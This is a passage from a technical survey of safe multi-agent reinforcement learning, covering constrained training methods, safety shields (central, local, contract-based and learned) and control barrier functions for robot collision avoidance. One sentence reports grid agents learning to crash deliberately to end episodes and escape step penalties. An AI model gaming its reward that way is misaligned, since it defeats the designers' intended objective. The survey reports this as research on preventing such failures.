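Du, Gou and Cai (2025), in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, introduced SS-MARL, which combines a graph network with MACPO's style of update. It extends the recovery step to agents with several limits by giving the most weight to the limit that an agent has exceeded furthest. They also created a benchmark, Safe MPE, by adding costs to a common set of simulated particle tasks. In its main task, each agent must reach its own goal without hitting other agents or obstacles, and the limit is an average of one collision per agent per 100-step run.

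The table below shows the results of 100 test runs for each team size. Collision counts are divided by the number of agents because Du and colleagues appear to report team totals. InforMARL is a graph-network method that puts a collision penalty in the reward. The MACPO version has a memory and access to the whole state.

| Method | Collisions per agent with 3, 6 and 9 agents | Runs in which all agents reached their goals |
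|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 100%, 93%, 3% |
| InforMARL | 1.3, 1.9, 1.6 | 98%, 52%, 0% |
| MACPO | 2.6, 3.9, 4.2 | 87%, 0%, 0% |

On this reading, SS-MARL stayed within its limit at every team size, while MACPO exceeded the same limit at every size. MACPO's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the neural-network version doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. However, the comparison comes from the SS-MARL paper and uses a task that suits graph networks, so it may favor SS-MARL. With nine agents, SS-MARL was the only method with a positive average reward, but the whole team almost never finished the task.

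Training on a small team and then enlarging it worked better. A model trained with three agents guided 96 agents to their goals with a success rate above 90%, though the runs were twice as long as in training, which may explain part of the improvement. The agents averaged fewer than five collisions each per run, or fewer than 480 in total. Scaled to the longer runs, the training limit would allow two per agent.

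These collisions happen partly because the limit applies to the average number of collisions. In a smaller test with two agents, Du and colleagues set the limit at one and then at six collisions per run, and both times the average settled near the limit during training. The looser limit produced shorter, riskier paths. Du and colleagues also ran one demonstration with three miniature vehicles and one with six, both without a collision.

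### Learning from neighbours and pairs

Agents on a large network may also have to learn without a central trainer. In *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) let each agent exchange policy parameters and penalty weights only with its immediate neighbours. Each agent estimates these values for all agents, and repeated averaging brings the estimates closer to the true values. Each agent's policy also depends on the states and parameters of nearby agents.

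The method was tested on 25 simulated transmitters that share 16 wireless access points. A transmission fails if another transmitter uses the same access point at the same time. Each transmitter is limited to sending in roughly 36% of time slots. Over 16 training runs, the method delivered more packets than both MAPPO-Lagrangian and an earlier method in which each agent's policy ignores its neighbours. All three methods started over the limit, and the new one got under it first and by the largest margin.

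This is weak evidence about coupled constraints, because a transmitter can always meet its own budget by staying silent, whatever the others do. The agents are coupled mainly through their rewards. Dai and colleagues also report budget use averaged across agents, which can be within the limit even when some agents exceed theirs. Their convergence theorem does not cover safety, and they acknowledge that training may converge to a policy that violates the constraints.

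Collisions involve pairs of agents, and *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) presents a method built around pairs. A coordination graph links agents whose actions affect a common reward or constraint. For each linked pair, one network predicts future reward and another predicts future safety. All pairs share these two networks, so ten agents need no more networks than three. The agents choose a joint action by passing messages about which combinations of actions score best for each pair.

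The penalty weight $\lambda$ is applied only when the agents act, so a designer can try many trade-offs between reward and safety without retraining the agents. In Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' example, action A has a predicted reward of 10 and a safety score of −5, while action B has a reward of 9 and a score of −1. The totals are $10-5\lambda$ and $9-\lambda$, so the agent switches from A to B once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25.

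Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested teams of 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents that had to spread out over a set of targets without colliding. A single trained model offered better combinations of coverage and safety than five other methods, including MAPPO-Lagrangian, which needed a separate model for each trade-off. The designer still has to find a safe weight by testing. The theory assumes that each agent's movement depends only on its own state and action, so it doesn't cover collisions that knock agents off course. It also assumes strong duality, which fails in Alatur and colleagues' two-agent game.

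## How does one central shield block unsafe joint actions?

The trained teams described so far still broke their limits at times, because their safety depended on what they had learned. A central shield checks each joint action before it takes effect and replaces it if it is unsafe, both during and after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work on reactive systems, which respond continuously to their surroundings, and dates the first shielded learning agents to 2018. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended shields to several agents that learn at the same time.

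### From a safety rule to a game

A designer first writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The rule against collisions is $\Box\neg\text{collision}$, where $\Box$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not". A program translates the formula into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur. The automaton for this rule enters a bad state as soon as a collision happens.

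A second automaton models the environment. It can be coarse because it only has to cover what matters for safety. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that a search-and-rescue team could build one from low-resolution satellite images and let the robots learn the rest. For collisions, *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) uses only the agents' relative positions.

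The two automata together form a game with two players. All the agents count as one player, which chooses joint actions. The environment is the other player, and the program assumes that it will do the worst it can. The program then works backwards from the unsafe states $D_0$:

$$D_{k+1}=D_k\cup\{\,s:\ \text{for every joint action } a \text{ there is a response } e \text{ with } \delta(s,a,e)\in D_k\,\}$$

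Here $\delta(s,a,e)$ is the state that follows when the agents choose $a$ in state $s$ and the environment responds with $e$. Each round adds the states in which the agents can no longer avoid the unsafe states already found. When a round adds no states, the remaining states form the winning region, from which the agents can stay safe forever. The shield allows a joint action only if every state it can lead to is in that region.

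A shield may therefore have to act well before an accident. In an example by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone can fly north or east, and the wind can push it north-east towards a building. In a cell next to the building, either move can end in a crash, so the cell is dangerous. A cell is also dangerous if the wind can push the drone from there into the first cell. The calculation finds cells from which the wind can force a crash in three moves.

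If the agents cannot be safe against everything the environment might do, a shield can allow a small risk. It permits an action if the agents could still keep the probability of an accident below a threshold by being as cautious as possible afterwards. In another example by Könighofer and colleagues, the threshold is 10% over four steps, and a risky action has a 10% chance of causing an accident. The shield permits this action at every step because its calculation always assumes caution afterwards. An agent that takes the risk all four times has an accident with probability $1-0.9^4$, or 34%. A stricter shield could count the risks already taken, but it would be harder to compute and would tend to restrict the agent more.

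### Two agents in a corridor

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate the method with six cells in a row. A blue agent is in cell 3 and an orange agent is in cell 4, and each can move left, move right or stay. The model records only $d$, the blue agent's position minus the orange agent's, which is −1 here. Three of the nine joint actions are unsafe, including the one in which the agents try to swap places:

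| | Orange: left | Orange: stay | Orange: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue: left | safe | safe | safe |
| Blue: stay | collision | safe | safe |
| Blue: right | collision | collision | safe |

The safety formula forbids $d=0$, these three joint actions when $d=-1$, and their mirror images when $d=1$. The game also covers the case where two agents are two cells apart and both step into the cell between them, which the formula does not list, because that joint action leads to $d=0$.

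Suppose the blue agent chooses "stay" and the orange agent chooses "left". The shield replaces (stay, left) with (stay, stay) and gives the orange agent, whose action it changed, a penalty of −1. Könighofer and colleagues warn that such replacements can confuse a learner unless the training program credits the reward to the action that took effect. Melcer and colleagues do this and add a second, artificial record in which the blocked action earns a penalty.

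A shield can also list the safe actions in advance and restrict the choice to them. This is simple for a single agent. In the corridor, as in the 0/1 example, the list has to contain pairs of actions and the agents need a way to agree on one, but the team keeps all six safe pairs. Adalat and colleagues use a centrally controlled team with a central shield as the upper benchmark for reward when they test shields that work without communication.

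### Who has to yield?

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues require minimal interference from the shield. It may change only unsafe joint actions, and when it changes one, it must change as few agents' actions as possible.

A shield that changes as few actions as possible affects which robots have to yield. Suppose one robot's path crosses the paths of two others, which do not cross each other. The shield can stop either the first robot or the other two. It will always stop the first because that changes fewer actions, even if that robot carries the most urgent load.

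In the corridor, the rule leaves a tie because the shield could also prevent the collision with (left, left), which changes only the blue agent's action. In ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' example, the shield uses (stay, stay), so the orange agent has to wait and also receives the penalty. If a shield breaks such ties the same way every time, the same agent will keep receiving the penalties and will probably learn to keep out of the other's way.

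*Synthesis of minimum-cost shields for multi-agent systems* (Bharadwaj, Bloem, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed assigning a cost to each kind of interference. Their program can build either the minimum-cost shield or a fair one, and they demonstrated it on simulated warehouse drones. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, likewise criticises plain minimal interference for treating all interventions as equally important.

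### The cost of adding agents

The program can solve the game in time proportional to the game's size, but that size grows exponentially with the number of agents. On a grid of 100 cells, two robots have 10,000 possible arrangements and five robots have ten billion. If each robot has five actions, two robots have 25 joint actions and five robots have 3,125. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods can handle models with billions of states, so five robots on this small grid would be about the limit.

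In practice, the limit can come sooner. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to build one for a line of three cars, two of them agents. They stopped the computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the largest permitted gap between cars from 200 metres to 50, the computation finished in 78 minutes. Building separate shields for the same task took 3 seconds.

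*Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) treats safety as a path-planning problem that the agents solve together at runtime, instead of solving the whole game in advance. It proves that each agent's computing time grows at most with the square of the number of agents.

### Shields for regions and for groups

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' own solution is factored shielding, which divides the map into regions and gives each region a shield. In the corridor, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6. Moving from cell 4 to cell 3 takes the orange agent from one shield to the other, so both shields must allow the move. If the blue agent stays in cell 3, the shield there blocks the move, and the orange agent stays in cell 4. Because the move can be blocked, the shield for cells 4 to 6 keeps other agents out of cell 4 until the orange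 agent has left.

This precaution causes delays. Suppose two agents move right in single file, with the leader in cell 3 and the follower in cell 2. A central shield would let both move at once. But the shield for cells 1 to 3 has no information on whether the next shield will admit the leader, so it holds the follower back. In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) criticise factored shields because agents get stuck at borders in this way, even when their moves are safe. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' results are consistent with this criticism. On all four of their grid maps, agents took 4% to 17% more steps with factored shields than with a central one. Brorholt and colleagues add that dividing the map saves little computation unless very few agents interact.

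The borders of Xiao and colleagues' dynamic shields change as agents move. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next $k$ steps. A program merges the shields of agents that are close together and splits them when the agents move apart. It computes a new shield when the old one expires or an agent tries to leave the area the shield covers. In grid tests with four agents, neither factored nor dynamic shields allowed any collisions, but agents with dynamic shields needed fewer steps to reach their targets. If all the agents gather in one place, however, their shields merge into one central shield. Looking only $k$ steps ahead makes this shield easier to compute than an ordinary central one, but the computation still increases with the size of the merged shield.

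Brorholt and colleagues object that checking only $k$ steps ahead does not guarantee safety forever. For example, if a vehicle needs five steps to stop but its shield checks only three steps ahead, the shield lets the vehicle keep its speed until an obstacle is three steps away, when braking can no longer prevent a crash. Xiao and colleagues' safety proof relies on computing a new shield whenever the old one runs out, but this is impossible once no safe action is left.

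### Collisions with and without shields

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested central shields on the four grid maps with two agents each. The agents used CQ-learning, in which each agent considers the other only where it has detected a conflict. After 1,000 training episodes, agents without a shield still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions per ten test episodes over ten training runs. Agents with a central shield had none, and on three maps they also reached their targets in fewer steps. In a separate test with agents that learned independently, raising the collision penalty did not reliably prevent collisions. On two maps, the agents gave up on their targets to avoid the penalty.

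A second experiment used four agents and MADDPG, a method in which each agent trains neural networks that include models of its teammates' policies. The agents had to reach targets in two simulated tasks, called cross and antipodal. A central shield for four agents was not feasible, so ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used factored shields. They counted every collision over 20,000 training episodes and averaged the totals over ten runs:

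| Task | Collisions without shields | Collisions with factored shields | Effect of the shields on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 207 | 0 | little difference |
| Antipodal | 14,419 | 0 | lower reward |

Without shields, the agents collided about once every 97 episodes in the cross task and about seven times every ten episodes in the antipodal task. They lost only 1 point per collision, so in the antipodal task it may have been worth colliding to reach the targets sooner. The shields removed this option, and the agents scored lower.

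Xiao and colleagues tested up to 12 agents in two tasks in which agents have momentum and need time to brake. Agents trained using MADDPG with a penalty for collisions averaged just over one collision in each task with 4 agents. With 12 agents, they averaged 38 in one task and 44 in the other. Dynamic shields prevented all collisions at every team size and led to higher average rewards. Control barrier functions, which limit how fast agents may approach danger, also prevented all collisions. Their average rewards were slightly higher than those with dynamic shields for 4 agents and slightly lower for 12.

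### What the guarantee assumes

These results come from simulations in which the shields had a correct model. A shield protects agents only from dangers that its model includes. Suppose the corridor model records how moves change the distance between the agents but leaves out the walls. If the blue agent is in cell 1, the orange agent is in cell 2 and both try to move left, the model predicts that they will stay one cell apart. But the wall stops the blue agent, and the orange agent runs into it. A coarse model is sound only if it allows for every outcome that can occur, including this collision.

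Xiao and colleagues also tested shields that relied on a model a neural network had learned from 300,000 simulated trials. These shields no longer prevented every collision, though more than 90% of time steps remained collision-free when the team grew from 4 agents to 8. The agents in this test also had no brake, so the learned model may not be the only cause of the collisions. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a learned model can build up and undermine the guarantee.

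The shield also relies on accurate information about the system's state. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot make a camera recognise an obstacle. If the sensors show only part of the state, designers can block every action that might be unsafe given the sensor readings. This can preserve safety, but it also blocks some harmless actions.

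Melcer and colleagues note that central shields assume instant communication. If two vehicles are driving towards each other, each at 20 metres per second, they get 4 metres closer during a delay of a tenth of a second, so a joint action that was safe when they reported their positions may be unsafe when the shield's reply arrives. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) presents shields that guarantee safety even when their information arrives late, and demonstrates them on autonomous driving. But if a vehicle loses its connection, a central shield can no longer check or correct its actions.

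## Can each agent carry its own shield?

A shield on board each agent keeps working when the connection to the others fails. In 2022, Melcer and colleagues showed how to split a central shield into local shields that need no communication after the design stage.

Such shields must be Cartesian, which means that every combination of individually permitted actions is safe. They must also be unambiguous, which means that if a shield has a state (a memory of past events on which later permissions depend), each agent can work out the next state without knowing what the others did.

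Under some rules, the Cartesian condition leaves agents almost no freedom. Melcer and colleagues give the example of a rule that an even number of agents must pick a certain action. If one agent switches between picking it and not picking it while the others stay the same, an even number becomes odd, so local shields can't permit any agent both choices. With ten agents, 512 of the 1,024 joint choices are safe, but local shields can permit only one of them. The loss is much smaller in the 0/1 example, where local shields keep two of the three safe pairs.

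The other condition is that what the agents observe always identifies the shield's state. It can fail if, for example, each agent controls a water valve and sees the flow through every valve but not whether the other valves are open. Sometimes no water flows through an open valve, so an agent that sees no flow through another valve cannot tell whether it was open. If the shield's next state depends on which valves were open, the agent cannot tell which state comes next.

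### Splitting a central shield

If a central shield exists and all agents see the same safety-relevant information, the designer can always pick one safe joint action for each situation and require each agent to carry out its part. This is safe but leaves the agents nothing to learn. Melcer and colleagues' algorithm starts from such a joint action and tries adding the agents' other actions one at a time. It keeps an action only if every new combination it creates is safe and the next state remains unambiguous.

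In the corridor from the previous section, where the blue agent stands just left of the orange one, a central shield allows six joint actions. Starting from (stay, stay), with the blue agent's action first in each pair, the algorithm takes four steps:

| Action considered | New combinations | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Blue: left | (left, stay) is safe | keep |
| Blue: right | (right, stay) is a collision | reject |
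| Orange: left | (left, left) is safe, but (stay, left) is a collision | reject |
| Orange: right | (stay, right) and (left, right) are safe | keep |

The blue agent may now stay or move left, and the orange agent may stay or move right. The team keeps four of its six safe pairs. It loses (left, left) and (right, right), so two robots in single file can no longer move in step. The result also depends on the starting pair. From (left, left), the algorithm would force the blue agent to move left and let the orange agent take any action, which keeps only three pairs.

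The order in which the algorithm considers the agents can give one of them right of way. Suppose one empty cell separates the two agents, so that the only unsafe joint action is for both to enter it. The agent that the algorithm considers first may enter the cell, and the other may not. Melcer and colleagues suggest shuffling the order, which would keep one agent from having priority everywhere. An agent with right of way still may not put another in a position where it has no safe action.

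They tested the method with two agents on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used. Out of 25 joint actions, the central shield allowed 23.3 on average and the local shields 22.1. These averages include many positions where the agents are far apart, and the local shields were stricter when the agents were close. Neither kind of shield allowed a collision. Over eight combinations of map and starting positions, the average reward with a central shield was between 72 and 90. With local shields, it ranged from 8 points lower to 3 points higher.

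Building the central shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. The splitting time grows only in proportion to the size of the central shield, so building that shield is still the obstacle for larger teams. The local shields also inherit any mistake in the central one. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their environment models with subtle but serious bugs before they had accurate models.

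### Agents that see different things

Robots with short-range sensors do not all have the same information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) extended the method to such teams. For these teams, computing local shields directly is a form of decentralised controller synthesis, the design of separate controllers that receive different observations. That problem is undecidable in general, so no program can solve every case. One obstacle is that a shield with more memory of the past may succeed where one with less fails, and no program can work out in every case how much memory is enough.

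Under partial observation, it also matters which agent adapts to the other. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. In one state they must choose the same action, in another they must choose different actions, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If agent 1 always chooses 0, agent 2 has to choose 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, which it cannot do without knowing the state. If agent 2 always chooses 0, agent 1 can adapt and the team is safe. An algorithm that sets permissions for each state separately can easily fix the action of agent 1, the only agent able to adapt.

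The number of ways to combine permissions across states grows exponentially, so Melcer and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver chooses a Cartesian safe set for every state, under two conditions. An agent may take an action only if the chosen sets permit it in every state that looks the same to that agent, and every observation must leave the agent at least one action. If the solver finds no solution, a safe shield may still exist. Adding one past observation can help; for example, an agent that sees only positions can work out velocities from two positions in a row.

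In the hardest test, two agents could see only adjacent cells and had to move at every step. Each had a flashlight that revealed the other agent up to five cells away for one step and then needed several steps to recharge. The 2022 method could not produce a shield for this task, but the SAT method could. The table shows average rewards. For agents without a shield, it also shows the number of safety violations per 100 runs in brackets.

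| Grid and recharge time | Local shields, no memory | Local shields, one past observation | Central shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6, 3 steps | 65 | 75 | 85 | 83 (7.2) |
| 6×6, 6 steps | −24 | 30 | 77 | 84 (5.5) |
| 10×10, 2 steps | −52 | 57 | 17 | 43 (6.9) |
| 10×10, 3 steps | −110 | 38 | 15 | 18 (9.3) |

On the small grid, the disadvantage of doing without communication grew steeply as the flashlight became less available. On the large grid, local shields with memory did better than the central shield, though the central shield's results varied widely between training runs. This may be because a central shield blocks an agent's action because of things the agent cannot see, so the rules seem to the agent to keep changing, which makes learning harder. Melcer and colleagues suggest this explanation for another task.

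*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives local shields more memory. Each shield keeps track of all the situations the team could be in, given what its agent has seen, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. In the paper's extreme example, two agents are blind, so their observations never change. A shield based only on the current observation would have to permit the same actions at every step. Yang and Yoshida instead specify a sequence of three safe team positions. Each shield advances through it one step at a time, so both agents reach their targets without colliding.

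In less scripted tests, the agents moved at random among their permitted actions. With three agents on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles, 97% of runs without a shield ended in a collision. The most permissive shield prevented all collisions, but when agents could see only one cell around them, it ran out of actions it could guarantee to be safe in 41% of runs. A real robot would then need a fallback. When agents could see two cells, this happened in only 2% of runs. A more cautious shield never ran out of safe actions, but it often kept the agents where they were, and fewer than 1% of its runs ended with all agents at their targets.

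Tracking possible situations also becomes computationally demanding, because the number of sets of situations grows exponentially with the number of situations. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces this computation for a single agent by dividing the model into smaller ones, with 16 in two of its tasks.

### Promises made in order

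Brorholt and colleagues compute each agent's shield from a small model that contains only what that agent observes, which avoids building a central shield. In their line of cars, each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

A car cannot guarantee this alone, because it cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it. A collision halts both cars, and the car that was hit can then no longer control the gap in front of it. Brorholt and colleagues solve this by ordering the guarantees from the back of the line to the front. The last car guarantees a safe gap to the car ahead without relying on any other car. The next car guarantees its own gap on the assumption that the last car will not hit it, and so on up the line.

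The order prevents circular arguments. Suppose both agents in the 0/1 example promise that the pair (1, 1) will never occur. If agent 1 assumes that agent 2's promise holds, (1, 1) cannot occur, so agent 1 seems free to choose 1. Agent 2 can reason the same way, and both choose 1. With an order, the first agent must keep its promise without assuming anything about the other.

One shield, computed in 6.5 seconds, worked for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten, because the cars face identical problems. The second test was a chemical plant with ten storage tanks that feed one another. No tank may overflow, and the two tanks that supply customers must not run empty. One of those two gets too little from its outside supplier to meet peak demand, so its shield has to assume that the tanks feeding it do not run empty either. Computing the plant's shields took less than a second.

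The promises also simplify training. Once the shields rule out being hit from behind, a car's experience depends only on the cars ahead, so Brorholt and colleagues can train the cars one after another from front to back, which they call cascading learning. Each car's score was the total of its distances to the car ahead over 100 seconds, so lower was better. The line's score averaged 26,435 with cascading learning, compared with 71,871 for shielded cars that acted at random. A single learner that controlled all the shielded cars did little better than random, probably because it had too many joint actions to explore.

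MAPPO used penalties instead of shields. Its best run had a lower cost, 16,854, but its cars followed one another so closely that they risked crashes, and many other runs had costs above 100,000. In the chemical plant, cascading learning had the lowest cost, at 172, compared with 291 for MAPPO and 292 for a single shielded learner.

Cascading learning optimises each agent's own cost, so it can miss a better result for the team. It also requires that the agents' dependencies form no loop. Brorholt and colleagues wrote the promises by hand and call finding them "an art", though they found natural choices in both tests.

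### Promises that support one another

Adalat and colleagues allow each agent to rely on the promises of all the others. They avoid the circular argument by checking the whole contract at once. First, the promises together must imply the team's safety rule. Second, the agents must be able to keep them using separate permissions. To check this, a program starts with the set $W_0$ of all states in which no promise is broken and repeatedly removes states:

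$$W_{k+1}=\{\,x\in W_k:\ \text{some } R^1\times\dots\times R^n \text{ leads only to states in } W_k\,\}$$

Here $R^i$ is a non-empty set of actions permitted to agent $i$. A state $x$ stays in the set only if the agents can be given permissions such that every combination of permitted actions leads to a state in the set. Once no more states drop out, the program certifies the contract if the starting state remains. In the 0/1 example, this check would never give both agents permission to choose 1, whatever they had promised.

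In their pressure-plate task, a runner must pass through two doors to reach a goal, and each door is open only while a particular teammate stands on a plate. The safety rule requires the runner to have a way back whenever it is in or beyond a door and has not reached the goal. A shield that must keep the runner safe whatever its teammates do can never let it through, because a teammate might step off a plate. In the contract, each teammate promises not to leave its plate before the runner reaches the goal, and the runner promises to follow the safety rule, so the runner can cross.

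The two teammates can stand still whatever the runner does, so promises made in order would work here too. In a foraging task, each agent depends on the other, because two agents must lift a heavy item together and a failed attempt breaks the rule. Neither can promise that its lift will succeed unless the other lifts at the same moment. The program can still certify the contract because it checks both promises together.

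Several contracts may be safe but lead to different rewards. Before training, the program lists candidate contracts and keeps those it can certify. For the car platoon it considered 12,001 and kept 22, and for foraging it considered 4,097 and kept 390. In the pressure-plate task it certified only one, so there was nothing to choose between. During training, the team uses one contract for a block of five or ten episodes. After trying each contract once, it picks the one with the highest value of

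$$\hat\mu_C+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+N)}{N_C}}$$

where $\hat\mu_C$ is the average team reward under contract $C$, $N_C$ is the number of blocks that used it, $N$ is the total number of blocks, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the team favours contracts it has rarely tried. Older blocks count for less, because the agents keep learning. The agents have to agree on a contract between episodes but need no communication during them. A stricter contract sometimes wins, because having fewer options can make it easier for agents to learn to coordinate.

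Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithms in six simulated environments, which also included trains on a single track, robots in a warehouse and agents laying routes on a grid. An ordinary local shield must be safe whatever the teammates do, and no such shields exist for the safety rule they chose in the warehouse, route-laying and pressure-plate tasks. In the route-laying task, for example, an agent cannot force a teammate off its reserved route. In the other three environments, agents using contracts earned more than agents with ordinary local shields, and their rewards came closer to those of a centrally controlled team with a central shield.

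The evidence is still limited, because each method had only three training runs per environment and no team had more than three learning agents. The ordinary local shields were also a weak baseline. Melcer and colleagues' 2022 algorithm already lets each agent rely on the limits placed on the others, so it can keep two safe pairs in the 0/1 example, where these shields keep only (0, 0). That algorithm was not among the 15 tested, so the tests do not show how much of the improvement comes from choosing between contracts.

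### Shields learned from violations

All these methods need a model of the environment and a written safety rule. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do without both. Their agents receive only a signal when a joint action has violated the rule. Each agent $i$ has a neural network that gives every action $a_i$ in state $s$ a safety score $F_i(s,a_i)$ between 0 and 1, and its shield permits actions that score above 0.5. During training, a formula combines the scores into a prediction for the whole joint action $a$:

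$$F(s,a)=\max\{\,D(s,a),\ \min_i F_i(s,a_i)\,\}$$

The target for $F$ is 1 if the joint action was safe and close to 0 if it was not. $F$ can be near 0 only if at least one agent's score is near 0, so learning that a joint action is unsafe forces at least one agent to block its part of that action. The extra network $D$ covers safe joint actions that the local shields have to block. In the 0/1 example, agent 2 might give action 1 a score of 0 to rule out (1, 1). The safe pair (0, 1) then also has a minimum score of 0, and $D$ can supply the missing 1. The networks also rescale each agent's scores so that the highest is always 1, so every agent always has at least one allowed action.

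Melcer and colleagues tested this on a grid map and in two kitchens based on the game Overcooked, where two cooks must prepare soup without colliding. In all three, violations fell to zero during training. On the grid, the agents at first learned to crash deliberately, because a crash ended the episode and avoided the small penalty for each further step. The learned shield soon blocked this. In the kitchens, shielded agents received nearly as much reward as agents without a shield, while agents trained with a large penalty for collisions never learned to cook usefully.

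The learned shield does not guarantee safety, because agents must commit violations before the networks can learn to prevent them, and even then the shield is only as reliable as the networks' predictions. The method also assumes that every agent sees the whole state and that every state has a safe joint action. The second assumption does not hold for vehicles that need time to brake.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a single agent's experience to learn a model of how the environment behaves, then computes a cautious shield from that model instead of learning the shield directly. By default, it recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

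### Comparing central and local shields

Local shields remove the need for communication during use, but most of them still require someone to model the team beforehand:

| Type of shield | Communication in use | Needed beforehand | Computation | Lost freedom or reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | at every step | model and rule | exponential in the number of agents | blocks only unsafe joint actions |
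| Split from a central shield | none | model and rule | central shield first, then a quick split | about 5% of joint actions with two agents on a grid, far more for rules such as the even-number rule |
| Ordered promises | none | model, rule and handwritten promises | seconds for ten cars | unknown for ten cars, because a central shield was out of reach |
| Circular contracts | none | model, rule and possible promises | a check of the whole team's model for each candidate | rewards close to central control in small teams |
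| Learned | none | examples of violations | neural-network training | small in the kitchens, but no guarantee |

Only ordered promises clearly reduce the computation for large teams. Checking circular contracts requires tracking the state of the whole team and the progress of every promise, so the model for each check can be even larger than the one used for a central shield.

### When an agent breaks its promise

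The proofs behind local shields assume that every agent stays within its permissions. A learner's shield blocks any action that would exceed them, but a robot can still slip, lose power or run faulty software, and a vehicle from another owner may have no shield at all.

With ordered promises, the damage spreads in only one direction. If the third car from the back hits the fourth, the fourth stops and may be unable to keep its own promise. The promises of the last two cars still hold because they do not depend on the third car.

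A circular contract has no such protected part. If a teammate in the pressure-plate task steps off its plate after the runner has passed the door, the door closes and the runner has no way back, although it followed its own shield throughout. If the teammate steps off while the runner is still outside, the team's rule still holds, and a central shield could keep the runner where it is. But the contract is already broken, and Adalat and colleagues define the local shields only for states in which it is intact. Unless the designer has added a separate fallback, the runner's shield therefore permits no action, even though standing still would be safe.

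## When two moving robots must keep apart, which one gives way?

The shields described so far permit or block separate actions, such as moving one cell to the left. A robot that can choose any speed needs a limit on its speed instead, and a control barrier function supplies one. This is a function of the state that is non-negative when the state is safe and that limits how fast agents may approach danger. For two robots facing each other on a line, it can be as simple as this:

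$$h=g-D,\qquad \frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\kappa h$$

Here $g$ is the gap between the robots, $D$ is the minimum distance they must keep, and $h=g-D$ is the safety margin. Under the condition, the margin may shrink at a rate of at most $\kappa h$, so the robots must close the gap more slowly as the margin gets smaller. If they approach each other at speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$, the margin shrinks at $v_1+v_2$, and the condition becomes $v_1+v_2\le\kappa(g-D)$.

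Suppose the gap is 3 metres, the required distance is 1 metre and $\kappa$ is 1 per second. The margin is 2 metres, so the closing speed may be at most 2 metres per second. At a gap of 2 metres the limit falls to 1 metre per second, and at 1 metre it falls to zero. Robots that always obey the condition never come closer than 1 metre.

The condition limits only the sum of the two speeds. If each robot's task calls for 1.5 metres per second, the outcome depends on what each assumes about the other:

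| Assumption or agreement | Speeds | Closing speed (limit 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Each assumes that the other stands still | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 |
| Each assumes that the other approaches at 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Equal split | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Unequal split | 0.5 and 1.5 | 2 |

In the first case, neither robot slows down and together they break the condition. With perfect brakes and no delay, they would still avoid a collision, because each would slow as the margin shrank. But if they update their speeds only once a second, they close the 3 metres between them before the next update. With either agreed split, they would be exactly 1 metre apart at that moment. If each robot assumes the worst, they stay safe but use only half the allowed speed.

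An agreed split is a contract that sets a speed limit for each robot. Any combination of speeds within these limits is safe, so each split gives a Cartesian safe set. But as in the 0/1 example, a split may not suit the situation. If robot 2 has parked, an equal split still limits robot 1 to 1 metre per second, although 2 metres per second would be safe.

### Equal shares and shares by braking ability

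In 2008, Jur van den Berg and colleagues introduced reciprocal velocity obstacles, a method in which two robots share the work of avoiding a collision equally. In their 2011 version, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), each robot calculates the smallest change in relative velocity that would prevent a collision and makes half of it. If each robot made the whole change, both would swerve, find the way clear and turn back, and the conflict would return. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, note that the reciprocal method avoids these oscillations.

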